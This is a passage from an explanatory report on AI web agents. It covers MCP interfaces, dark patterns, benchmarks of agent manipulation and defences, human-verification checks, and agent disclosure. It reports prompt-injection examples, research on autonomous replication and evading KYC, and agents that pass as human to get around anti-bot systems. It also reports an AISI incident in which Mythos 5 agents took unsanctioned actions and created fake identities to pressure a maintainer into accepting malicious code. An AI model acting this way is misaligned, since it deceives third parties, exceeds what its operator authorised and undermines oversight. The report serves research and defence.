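Lù and colleagues also objected that MCP does not keep track of state. An agent that had received a list of white shoes would have to request the whole list again to see it sorted by price. A shop might get around this by giving each list of search results a number, like the basket numbers in the current specification, but the objection about standardisation still holds.

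The proposal would support human control mainly by letting a site give agents fewer powers than people have on the page. An agent might pay with a card through a password manager without being able to read the card number. It might need the user's explicit confirmation before it deletes an account, and the site could ask for a passkey or fingerprint to make sure the user is the one confirming.

MCP already supports part of this, because a server can show each caller only the tools its permissions allow. But these limits apply only to agents that use the agent interface. An agent that opens the ordinary page with the user's login can do anything the user can, and the site may not be able to tell it is an agent. The site therefore needs either a way to recognise agents or an interface good enough that they choose it. Lù and colleagues mainly offer incentives to website owners, such as a queue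 that limits how many agents can visit at once and keeps the site fast for people.

Other researchers want to redesign the whole computer. *Position: Digital Agents Require Unified Agent-Native Environments* (2026) argues for an "agent-native computer" that offers its functions in forms suited to language models. Its demonstration, AgentVM, runs on top of a modern operating system. It combines the graphical interface with text commands, so that both act on the same system state, and divides what the agent sees into separate views. The paper calls such a unified environment essential for general-purpose agents, which seems too strong because agents already do well on many tasks with ordinary interfaces. An agent with access to both kinds of interface can also still make poor choices, as the hybrid agent on the business platforms did.

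The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) treats today's screen agents as a step toward operating systems made for machines. Such systems might include lasting identities for agents, explicit permissions and action logs that people can audit, none of which requires removing the screen.

### What a tool call reveals and hides

A screen agent leaves a record of clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. To interpret a click 405 pixels across and 157 down, someone has to check what was on the screen at that point. A tool call is much easier to inspect because it names the action and lists the arguments. The server can reject an order for minus one pairs of shoes before carrying it out. Since July 2026, requests have also carried the tool's name in a separate header, so a company's network can block a particular tool without reading the rest of the request.

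| | Shoe order on the page | Shoe order by tool call |
|---|---|---|
| The action | A click whose meaning depends on the screen | A named action, such as `add_item` |
| The choice of shoe | Photo, price and size, side by side | A product number, plus any details the server returns |
| The record | Screenshots and positions | Name, arguments and result, if someone logs them |
| A "no returns" warning | Next to the button | Only if the server includes it |
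| A pause before paying | The checkout page | Only if the server or the AI application adds one |

A log can show what the agent requested and what the server reported, but not what else the server did. The company that runs the server writes each tool's name and description, and nothing in the format prevents a tool called `add_item` from also signing the customer up for a newsletter. The specification tells clients not to trust a server's notes about how a tool behaves unless they trust the server.

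Bypassing the web page matters most when the page contains a check that the server does not repeat. Lù and colleagues' warning about powerful API keys concerns internal APIs, which companies build for their own web pages and which may leave such checks to the page. They add that uncontrolled use could run up unexpectedly large bills. The general remedy is to enforce the checks on the server, where they apply to every caller.

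MCP requires servers to control access and validate all inputs, but it doesn't require human oversight. It only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show users the arguments, ask them to confirm sensitive operations and keep a log. So a shop could rely on its checkout page to slow customers down, an AI application could call the shop's tools without asking the user, and both would comply with the protocol.

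Wang and colleagues expect the human interface to remain mainly for supervision, debugging and exceptions. These uses would work better with WebMCP than with a separate server, because the user can see the page while the agent acts on it, although this helps only if the user is looking.

### Hard cases

Wang and colleagues define an agent interface as a layer designed for machines to call, with structured inputs, explicit meanings and deterministic execution. An MCP tool that adds shoes to a basket fits this definition well. A2A is also plainly made for agents, but it fits poorly because the receiving agent may handle the same message differently each time. It is better to treat whom an interface is for and how predictably it behaves as separate questions.

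Accessibility markup is hard to classify for a different reason. Developers write it to help people, but it resembles an agent interface because a program, the screen reader, processes it. A shop that labels its size buttons properly helps both blind customers and agents, without building anything specifically for agents.

Text commands can be made for people or for agents, and both kinds look the same in a terminal window. People were typing commands long before language models existed, and many commands are still designed for someone to read the output or answer a question. The toolkit used in the matched desktop comparison creates text commands specifically for agents.

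The Model Context Protocol's notes on its July release (2026) describe an extension called MCP Apps that lets a server supply a visual interface along with its tools. A shop could use it to show the customer the shoes inside the AI application, which would restore some of what a bare tool call leaves out.

The hardest case is a tool that merely wraps a website. Lù and colleagues mention the possibility of an MCP server with its own agent that navigates sites on the client's behalf. A tool called `buy_shoes` would look like an agent interface, with a name, typed arguments and a log entry. But behind it, a browser would still be clicking through pages made for people and dealing with pop-ups and pre-ticked boxes that the user doesn't see. A CAPTCHA or a redesigned checkout could stop it, and the reason might not appear in the log.

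## Web pages designed to steer people

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices against their own interest. A pre-ticked box that an agent's `buy_shoes` tool clicks past may be one. Designers made dark patterns to work on people, but agents now encounter them on the same pages. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it covered.

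### Persuasion, bad design and prompt injection

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gives three conditions for a dark pattern. It must be deceptive or manipulative, which excludes ordinary advertising; intentional, which excludes bad design; and part of the interface itself, which excludes phishing and malware.

Pre-ticked boxes differ from prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. A pre-ticked box contains no instructions, and the site's operator gets what they want if the agent leaves it ticked.

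| | Ordinary persuasion | Bad design | Dark pattern | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent box | An empty box with a reason to tick it | A tick left over from a template | A tick meant for people who overlook it | Text telling AI assistants to accept |
| Fee | A low total price in large type | A delivery charge that appears late because the shop needs the address first | A compulsory fee held back until the buyer has nearly finished | Text telling AI assistants to leave the fee out of their report |
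| Countdown | A timer for a sale that really ends | A timer set to the wrong time zone | A timer that restarts for every visitor | Text telling AI assistants to buy before the timer runs out |

Intent is the hardest condition to apply, because a fee disclosed late by accident can look identical to one disclosed late on purpose. Deception is not always clear-cut either. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated marketplaces that showed every price correctly before purchase and favoured certain products only through the order, prominence and timing of the information. They don't count this as an attack, but they point out that regulators restrict some of these practices, including disclosing fees late, because true statements can still leave a misleading impression.

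Dark patterns differ from prompt injection, and a defence against one may do little against the other. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, tested Spotlighting, a prompt-injection defence that separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. On pages with a single dark pattern, it reduced the pattern's success rate only from 29.5% to 26.1%.

Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, compared both kinds of steering in the same simulated booking tasks, using 17 open-weight models. When a planted review told AI assistants to pass on personal details, a requested detail reached the provider in 41% of attempts, against 0.7% without the review. A form that gave no command but marked two unnecessary fields "recommended" raised the share of attempts in which the assistant gave away an unneeded detail from 2.4% to 58%.

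### What DECEPTICON measured

DECEPTICON, from December 2025, is a set of 700 web tasks. Cuvin and colleagues generated 600 of them with AI and took the other 100 from live websites, saving copies so the pages would not change. Each task has an objective (for example, buying a bouquet for under $30), a goal state (the order confirmation for the cheapest bouquet that qualifies) and a dark pattern (pre-ticked premium delivery). Every task can be completed while avoiding the dark pattern.

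The researchers scored task success and steering separately. The success rate is the share of attempts that reached the goal state, even with extra items in the order. Effectiveness is the share of attempts in which the dark pattern worked, whether or not the agent finished the task. An agent that buys the right flowers along with an unwanted vase counts as both successful and steered. Each agent tried each task ten times. For the generated tasks, the researchers also made control pages without the dark pattern. Every agent succeeded on these at least 98.7% of the time, so the tasks were not too hard.

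On the generated pages, dark patterns worked on the six agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, with an average of 71%. They worked on people 31.0% of the time, in a test with 200 participants who did not know about the patterns. On the saved live pages, they worked on agents about 66% of the time on average, a little below the "over 70%" in the paper's summary, and on people 33.4% of the time. The live pages are an important check because the generation process made the patterns harder based on an agent's attempts, which could have biased the generated pages against agents.

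The gap between agents and people was widest for social proof, such as a notice that many others are viewing an item, which worked on agents 60% to 94% of the time and on people 17.7%. Sneaking, which includes hidden fees and pre-selected extras, worked on people 54.5% of the time and on the best agent 50.0%.

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found in *SusBench* that people and agents behaved much more alike. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and tested 29 people and five agents. Both groups avoided pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, and both avoided fake social proof more than 85% of the time. The kind of request may explain part of the disagreement with DECEPTICON. One DECEPTICON task asks for "the best Air Fryer", so the agent has to look for a way to judge which is best. In one SusBench example, fake social proof promotes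 a free trial the user never asked for.

### TrickyArena's better agents

In a study first released in October 2025, Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four imitation websites with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on or off. With one pattern on, six agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. Agents that were better at the tasks fell for the patterns more often. BrowserUse completed 76.3% of tasks on clean pages and fell for 69.3% of the patterns, while WebArena's agent completed 30.8% and fell for 14.9%.

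Much of the weaker agents' apparent safety came from failing at their tasks. In 67% of its runs, WebArena's agent neither finished the task nor fell for the pattern. The researchers watched 50 recordings of such runs by the three weaker agents, and in most of them the agent got stuck at an obstacle or failed before the pattern could affect it.

Task failure doesn't fully explain the gap between the agents, however. Among completed tasks, BrowserUse still fell for the pattern in 77% of runs and WebArena's agent in 22%. The weaker agent may have completed easier tasks, which would make this comparison unfair too.

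All six agents ran on GPT-4o, so the result is evidence about the software around the model, but not about whether a smarter model is easier to fool. Ersoy and colleagues also tested other models in three of the agents. These agents fell for 65.8% of the patterns with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51.3% with GPT-4o, although the three models did about equally well on tasks without the patterns.

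### Agents alone, people alone, and people supervising

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (September 2025) looked more closely at why dark patterns work. In the first phase, they gave six agents 16 tasks, each on its own imitation website with a different dark pattern. Four of the agents were general-purpose models in the Browser Use framework, and two were commercial products, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use.

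All six agents avoided falling for false urgency, scarcity claims and shaming, but seldom because they noticed anything wrong. No agent identified a manipulation in its written reasoning in more than six of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o avoided an emotional appeal by picking the first reasonably priced item, which would fail if the shop put the promoted item first.

Agents often failed to avoid a pattern even when they noticed it. All four Browser Use agents failed the task with the pre-ticked box. Two of them, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, noted that the box for sharing information was already ticked and left it ticked. In another task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw a duplicate item in the cart and went to the checkout anyway. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user whenever protection took extra steps. This fits what the agents did,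 although their written reasoning may not reflect why they did it.

In the second phase, 22 people did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, the strongest agent from the first phase. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause or reject. The percentages are the shares of people who avoided each pattern.

| Dark pattern | Operator alone | People alone | People supervising |
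|---|---|---|---|
| Forced registration | Stopped to ask | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | Stopped to ask | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Stopped to ask | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Bad defaults, such as a pre-ticked box | Stopped to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | Stopped to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Social proof | Avoided | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Bait and switch | Avoided | 70.0% | 91.7% |
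| Hiding information until late | Avoided | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Emotional or sensory manipulation | Avoided | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Nagging | Avoided | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Visual emphasis on one option | Avoided | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Scarcity and popularity claims | Avoided | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Adding steps, choice overload, urgency, shaming | Avoided | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Averaged over the 16 patterns, avoidance rose from about 72% to about 85%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped with 14 patterns, but their figures show avoidance rising for ten, unchanged for four and falling for two. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person changes a pattern's figure by roughly nine points, and the drop for social proof amounts to one person.

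Operator stopped to ask for confirmation on five dark patterns, the same five that its human supervisors avoided least often. It avoided the other 11 by itself. When Operator asked, it left the decision to a person, who often fell for the pattern. Only a quarter of the supervisors avoided registering for an account they did not need.

People and agents failed for different reasons. Several people skimmed the page for whatever stood out and missed the terms that mattered. Others registered because websites usually ask them to. But people were better than agents at correcting an obviously wrong result. When the site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of those working alone noticed and fixed it.

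Supervision didn't remove these habits, and it narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. They reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Thirteen of the 22 people said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some of the improvement came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which avoids the dark pattern but leaves the task unfinished.

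### Are more capable agents more exposed?

DECEPTICON contains the main evidence that manipulative web designs work better on more capable agents. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen-2.5-VL model, and the designs' effectiveness rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. It also rose from 37.6% to 71.2% when they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 256. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy Air Fryer B before it was gone forever. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. When it reasoned for longer, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a clue that Air Fryer B was worth having.

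In the same study, however, OpenAI's o3 was no easier to steer when it reasoned for longer. GPT-5 also fell for 70.8% of the patterns, compared with 78.5% for the older GPT-4o.

As in TrickyArena, an agent can also score well on this measure because it makes little progress on its task. The smallest Qwen model succeeded in only 11.7% of attempts, and in at least 49.8% it neither succeeded nor fell for the pattern. The largest was steered more often, but it also succeeded more than three times as often, in 38.6% of attempts.

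Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by counting an attempt as a success only if the agent makes the right choice for the user. In both, more capable models did better. In the marketplaces built by Li and colleagues, exactly one product meets all of the user's requirements and best fits their preferences. Across five model families, agents bought it in 78.6% of attempts on neutral pages and 17.3% on pages designed to steer them. In the general shop with steering, the three sizes of GPT-5.6, from smallest to largest, bought it 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time with little reasoning. With more reasoning, the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, bought it 90.0% of the time. In Liu's study, success rose from 10% for the smallest Gemma 4 model to 82% for the largest.

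It therefore seems wrong to infer that better models are easier to fool. But better agents reach checkout more often, and they are still far from immune to steering. When Li and colleagues expanded the shop to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning fell from 90.0% on neutral pages to 0% with steering. In all 50 attempts, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements.

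Position on the page had a strong effect. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. Revealing fees late also influenced purchases. When only the product page showed the full price, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra bought the misleadingly priced product in 35 of 60 attempts.

Pre-ticked extras and countdowns made little difference in Liu's tests. The agents had standing instructions to choose the cheapest suitable option and buy no unrequested extras, and they had only six options to compare, which probably made both tricks easier to resist.

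Even a newer model can complete a task while granting more access than the task requires. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents choose permissions, such as whether to give a service access to one photo or all of them. When the page highlighted and pre-selected the broadest option, GPT-6 Luna completed every task but chose the narrowest sufficient permission only 40% of the time. Measuring only task completion would miss these excess permissions.

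### Defences that worked

Warning an agent about dark patterns helps only a little. Ersoy and colleagues gave agents step-by-step instructions for avoiding the exact pattern on the page, and they still fell for it 43% of the time. In DECEPTICON, definitions and examples in the prompt raised average success from 23.4% to 42.6%. Using a second model to point out the suspicious element raised average success to 58.3%, but this helped less with patterns that take several steps to avoid.

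More recent defences work better when they compare what is about to happen with what the user asked for. Yang and colleagues built one called Veer. Suppose a shop has added a warranty to the cart. Pressing "checkout" is the right next step, but it would also buy the warranty. Veer infers from the user's request that the user didn't authorise the warranty, plans how to remove it, carries out the plan while checking each change on the page, and then lets the agent continue.

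In TrickyArena, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, Veer cut the success rate of single dark patterns from 29.5% to 4.5% and raised task completion from 80.7% to 86.4%. Completion fell to 51.1% when Veer only blocked bad actions and did not repair the page.

Li and colleagues had their agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check whether it had searched enough and settled the important facts before paying. In the shop with 2,112 products, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0% to 80.0%. With similar advice in a prompt, the score reached only 13.3%, though the agent worked nearly as long. An agent using the method takes 2.6 times as long as the ordinary agent, and the method did little for a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which reached 4.2%.

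A checker can also avoid visual steering if it isn't shown the page. In the permissions test, Wang, Luo and colleagues ran the agent's own model a second time as a checker and gave it only the user's request, the text of the options and the agent's choice. If the agent and the checker disagreed, both reconsidered, and the checker's decision was final. Under the strongest steering, the share of correct choices rose to between 96% and 100% for all three agents tested, and they completed almost as many tasks as before.

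The quality of the checker matters a great deal. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check each click before an agent makes it. With the better of two checkers, one agent's deception failure rate fell from 23.5% to 1.5% and its success rate rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. The weaker checker eliminated the deception failures but lowered the success rate to 35.5%, apparently because it blocked too many harmless clicks. Simple filters can have little effect. When Liu hid promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields from two models, success rose by at most nine points.

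Sometimes an agent cannot safely complete a purchase. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes shops that change the price during the purchase or redirect the buyer to another site. GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well but consistently failed to detect these manipulations. When Yang and colleagues ran Veer on the same benchmark, a dark pattern worked once in 315 attempts, but Veer completed 41.0% of the purchases. In 90 of the 315 cases, the benchmark specifies no safe way to complete the order, so the agent should stop without buying.

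## Checks that the user is a real person

Shops that use dark patterns want visitors to reach the checkout, but they also want to keep out scrapers, spammers and people with stolen cards. Common measures are CAPTCHAs, codes sent to a phone or email address, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and robots.txt files.

### What each check establishes

A correct answer to a CAPTCHA is weaker evidence that a visitor is human than it used to be. In *FP-Agent*, a study of whether websites can recognise AI agents, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note that agents can now use their models' reasoning to solve CAPTCHAs.

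A code sent to a phone number or email address shows that whoever is signing up or logging in can read messages sent there. The account holder may share that access with a spouse, an assistant or an AI agent.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check, used mainly by financial firms, ties a customer to a named legal person, usually by comparing what the customer says with documents or official records. The check establishes who opened the account, but not who operates it later.

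Robots.txt doesn't check anything, so a program that ignores its instructions still receives the page unless something else blocks it. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria add that site owners often misconfigure the file and that AI bots sometimes misinterpret it.

| Measure | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | The visitor is probably human | Which human, and whether a program takes over afterwards |
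| Phone or email code | Someone or something can read that channel | Whether the reader is human, and whether it is the owner |
| KYC check | A named legal person stands behind the account | Who is using the account now, and with whose permission |
| robots.txt | Nothing, since every visitor can pass | Everything, including whether the visitor read the file |

Passing one of these checks is therefore poor evidence about the others. If the shoe buyer solves a CAPTCHA and then lets the agent take over, the shop has correctly detected a human, but the agent is now using the site. If the agent reads the login code from the user's inbox, the shop has confirmed the right account without any human taking part. A person who passes the CAPTCHA may also be a thief using someone else's card.

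Know-your-customer (KYC) checks give the strongest evidence of who is responsible, but they leave out much of what a firm needs to know about an agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes a wider set of checks called "Know Your Agent". A firm would also ask what the agent can do, which accounts and keys it holds, how much it may spend, and what evidence connects a payment to a user's instruction, because a customer's identity alone doesn't show whether they wanted the purchase.

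### Agents that act without a principal

An agent with a principal can usually get past these checks by asking that person to read out a code or open a bank account in their own name. An agent without a principal, such as a copy that has escaped its developer's control or one still running after its owner has lost track of it, has nobody to ask. It needs money and rented computers to keep running, but it has no legal name or phone contract.

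Financial firms check identity mainly to prevent fraud and money laundering. Know-your-customer (KYC) requirements limit such an agent only because their designers assumed that every customer would be a person or a company. They are therefore a hidden constraint of the kind described earlier, though they could be an unusually useful one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured part of this constraint. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, broke down autonomous replication, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself across computers, into four areas:

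- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- installing copies on new machines
- keeping those copies running for long periods

The study built 20 task families containing 86 tasks and tested five models on them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. The measure was generous, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

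AISI's April 2025 announcement, *RepliBench*, reports that models failed the KYC evaluation completely, although the simulated check was simple. The same models were good at using computing providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency transactions. AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers in traditional finance without human helpers, but expected later models to do much better on the KYC task.

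Overall scores did rise quickly. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at the early stages (obtaining computing power and money) and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running.

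The report mentions KYC as one example of what the benchmark covers but gives no separate score for it, so the rise doesn't show that models can now pass the check. The tasks are also simplified. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

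Still, it would be unwise to assume that agents will keep failing completely, as they did in early 2025. Those models are now far behind the best ones, and AISI gave a specific reason to expect improvement. KYC also restrains an agent only where firms apply it. An agent that can hold cryptocurrency, or that finds a person willing to open an account for it, may not need a bank's approval.

### Fake identities in a real test

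Most online accounts require much less proof than a bank account. An incident at AISI in July 2026 showed a possible consequence. The institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from those of public use.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

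The agent also left accounts behind with instructions for reusing them, and later agents in the exercise found the accounts and used them. Even a perfect check at sign-up would not have revealed that different agents were later using the accounts.

The incident shows that agreement among several accounts can be weak evidence that several people agree. The maintainer's code review worked better here because it didn't depend on who had sent the code. AISI adds that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The incident offers little evidence about KYC, since the fake identities did not have to convince a bank.

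One possible excuse for the model is that it thought the people were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

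These agents had an operator, which had set them a task but had not authorised them to deceive anyone. An agent can therefore cause the same problems as an agent without a principal, even when somebody is nominally in charge of it.

### What agents disclose

The checks would matter less if agents identified themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is AI. Companies that sell agent platforms to businesses generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent.

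The figure of 21 counts agents with missing documentation. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behave, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers have written down. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Each request a browser sends to a website comes from a network address and includes a user-agent string, a short text that names the software. Seven of the 30 agents publish stable strings and address ranges, which a site can use to recognise them. Six use strings like those of the Chrome browser and home or local network addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from.

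Some agents resemble human users without any deliberate disguise. Many run in browsers built on Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, and some run on the user's own computer and home connection. Such an agent looks like its user unless the developer adds something to distinguish it. Other developers advertise the resemblance. Staufer and colleagues report that Browser Use markets its agent's ability to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

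Developers also disagree about whether requests aimed at bots apply to agents. Six of the 30 agents have an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, while agents that carry out tasks for users often ignore it. For 16 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access.

Perplexity's defence is that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. The comparison has some merit, because site owners wrote robots.txt files for crawlers that collect pages in bulk, and an agent that opens one shoe page for one customer is doing something different. But it doesn't justify hiding that a visitor is an agent or crawler. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic signatures to evade blocks, and Amazon threatened legal action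 because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. As a result, site owners can neither verify nor control agents' access, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

### Can sites recognise agents anyway?

In *FP-Agent* (May 2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested whether a website can recognise agents that don't declare themselves. They built a site that recorded visitors' behaviour and sent seven agents to it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

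The researchers then trained a classifier to assign each visit to one of the seven agents or to a person. It could use 418 features of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 features of behaviour, such as typing speed. They measured its performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of visits assigned to a group that really belong to it. Recall, R, is the share of the group's visits that the classifier finds. A classifier that makes no mistakes scores 1 on both.

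| Information used | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser features | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Behaviour was so informative because no agent moved the mouse as people do. A person's pointer travels across the page, while an agent's appears where it clicks. Agents also pasted text, filled in fields directly or typed with only a few milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed more slowly and with much less regular timing.

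The perfect score probably overstates how well the method would work in a real shop. The agents ran on a small number of machines and the students used their own, so the classifier could partly learn to recognise the machines. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria warn that people and agents might well share browser features in practice. The classifier is also not designed to identify an agent missing from its training data, although one might still stand out from people if its pointer jumps from place to place.

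The classifier reached its best performance after about one minute of a visit when it used both kinds of features, but it needed about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. By then, most of the agents had finished the task. A shop could still hold the order for review, but it would be too late to keep the agent off the page.

These results come from agents that mostly made no effort to hide. Developers can change how an agent types and moves the pointer, and Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria expect an arms race in which the current signals become less reliable. For now, sites can probably detect many undeclared agents if they collect enough data, but common tools may detect far fewer.

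### The reward for staying undeclared

The researchers also put their website behind Cloudflare's free bot controls and turned on both settings for blocking AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some related requests from their developers' servers. Only Manus failed. It appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself.

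A site owner who used these settings would therefore have blocked an agent that identified itself while admitting several that did not. ChatGPT Agent was an exception, because it can sign its requests and still got through. The test covered only Cloudflare's free service, and paid services may detect more.

The incentive follows from a simple comparison. Suppose that a completed visit is worth v to an agent's developer. Sites block declared agents with probability d and catch undeclared ones with probability u. Being caught costs the developer an additional amount c, through a ban, a lawsuit or lost reputation. Declaring the agent pays better when:

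(1 − d)v > (1 − u)v − uc, which simplifies to d < u(1 + c/v)

If sites catch one undeclared visit in ten and the penalty equals the value of four visits, an agent is better off declaring itself only if sites block fewer than half of declared agents. If sites block all declared agents, the penalty has to exceed the value of nine visits to make declaring the better choice. If sites never catch undeclared agents, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

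When a site blocks all AI agents, some that used to identify themselves may come back looking like people. The block may still look successful to the site's owner, because agents that identify themselves disappear from the traffic reports. But the owner now knows less about the site's visitors and can no longer apply separate rules to agents, such as a limit on how many items they may order.

Better detection raises u, and legal penalties raise c. Site owners can also lower d themselves by admitting declared agents on reasonable terms. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria suggest that a site could serve agents a different version of its pages or apply specific controls to them, and fall back on detection for agents that don't identify themselves. The agent queue that Lù and colleagues propose would work similarly. A declared agent might wait a little longer but would still be able to buy the shoes.

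### What stricter checks would cost

Many site owners will be tempted to make checks for human users harder, which will first affect people who already find them difficult. A picture puzzle excludes blind users unless the site offers an alternative, and an audio puzzle doesn't help those who are also hard of hearing. As models get better at these puzzles, a version hard enough to stop them will also stop more people.

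Behavioural detection doesn't require users to solve a puzzle, but it may mistake people who use a keyboard or dictation for agents. Someone who navigates by keyboard may leave no pointer trail, and someone who dictates may enter a whole sentence at once, as the agents in *FP-Agent* did. The 56 undergraduates are too narrow a group to show how often the classifier would make this mistake. Even a 1% error rate would affect 10,000 of every million human visitors. Some disabled people also have the most to gain from an agent that can operate a badly designed page for them, so blocking agents can keep them from shopping.

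Checking for agents reduces everyone's privacy, because a shop can't know in advance which visitors are agents and has to record the browser features, typing and pointer movements of all of them. The researchers hashed their participants' network addresses and obtained their consent, but a shop would have commercial reasons to keep the data in a more revealing form. Requiring KYC from every customer would be even more intrusive, because a shoe shop would then hold identity documents it doesn't otherwise need.

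*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes putting the burden on agents instead. An agent that takes economically significant actions would need to belong to a registered legal entity, which the paper calls an A-corp, and to present its credentials. Investigators could trace the human principal if necessary, but the shop would not ordinarily learn the principal's identity. A person buying goods online would face the same checks as today.

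This protects privacy better than identifying every visitor, but it works only if the shop knows that the visitor is an agent. The paper recognises part of this difficulty, noting that developers could train models to verify themselves voluntarily, but that not every developer is trustworthy and users may get around the training. It therefore considers shutting unregistered agents out of legitimate financial infrastructure and making businesses that fail to verify agents share liability.

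Legitimate agents need a way to show whom they act for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the "cold start" problem of an agent that visits a new service where its user has no account. One protocol it covers, KYAPay, combines verified identity claims and payment information in a single token, so the agent can sign up and pay in one step. If the service relies only on a CAPTCHA and a phone code, the agent has to interrupt its user or find a way around the checks, and neither check gives the service much information about who will pay.

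How much a check burdens users also depends on where it comes in the process. *How to Count AIs* notes that banks already face heavier KYC requirements than coffee shops. Similarly, a shop could let anyone look at shoes, require a valid payment to order them, and leave proof of legal identity to the bank. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power could also ask for that proof. The shoe buyer would hardly notice, but an agent trying to run copies of itself without a principal would have to get past the identity check or find another supplier.

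## Laws written for human actors

When an agent buys shoes, different laws determine who accessed the shop's computer system, who agreed to pay, who bears the loss if the shoes are the wrong size, and who could in principle be prosecuted if the visit broke the law. None of these laws holds the agent itself responsible, but they can hold different people responsible, so identifying the person behind the agent does not settle what that person must answer for.

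US courts have made the most progress on questions of access. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered for the first time whether anti-hacking law lets an online store block its customers' AI agents.

### Amazon's case against Comet

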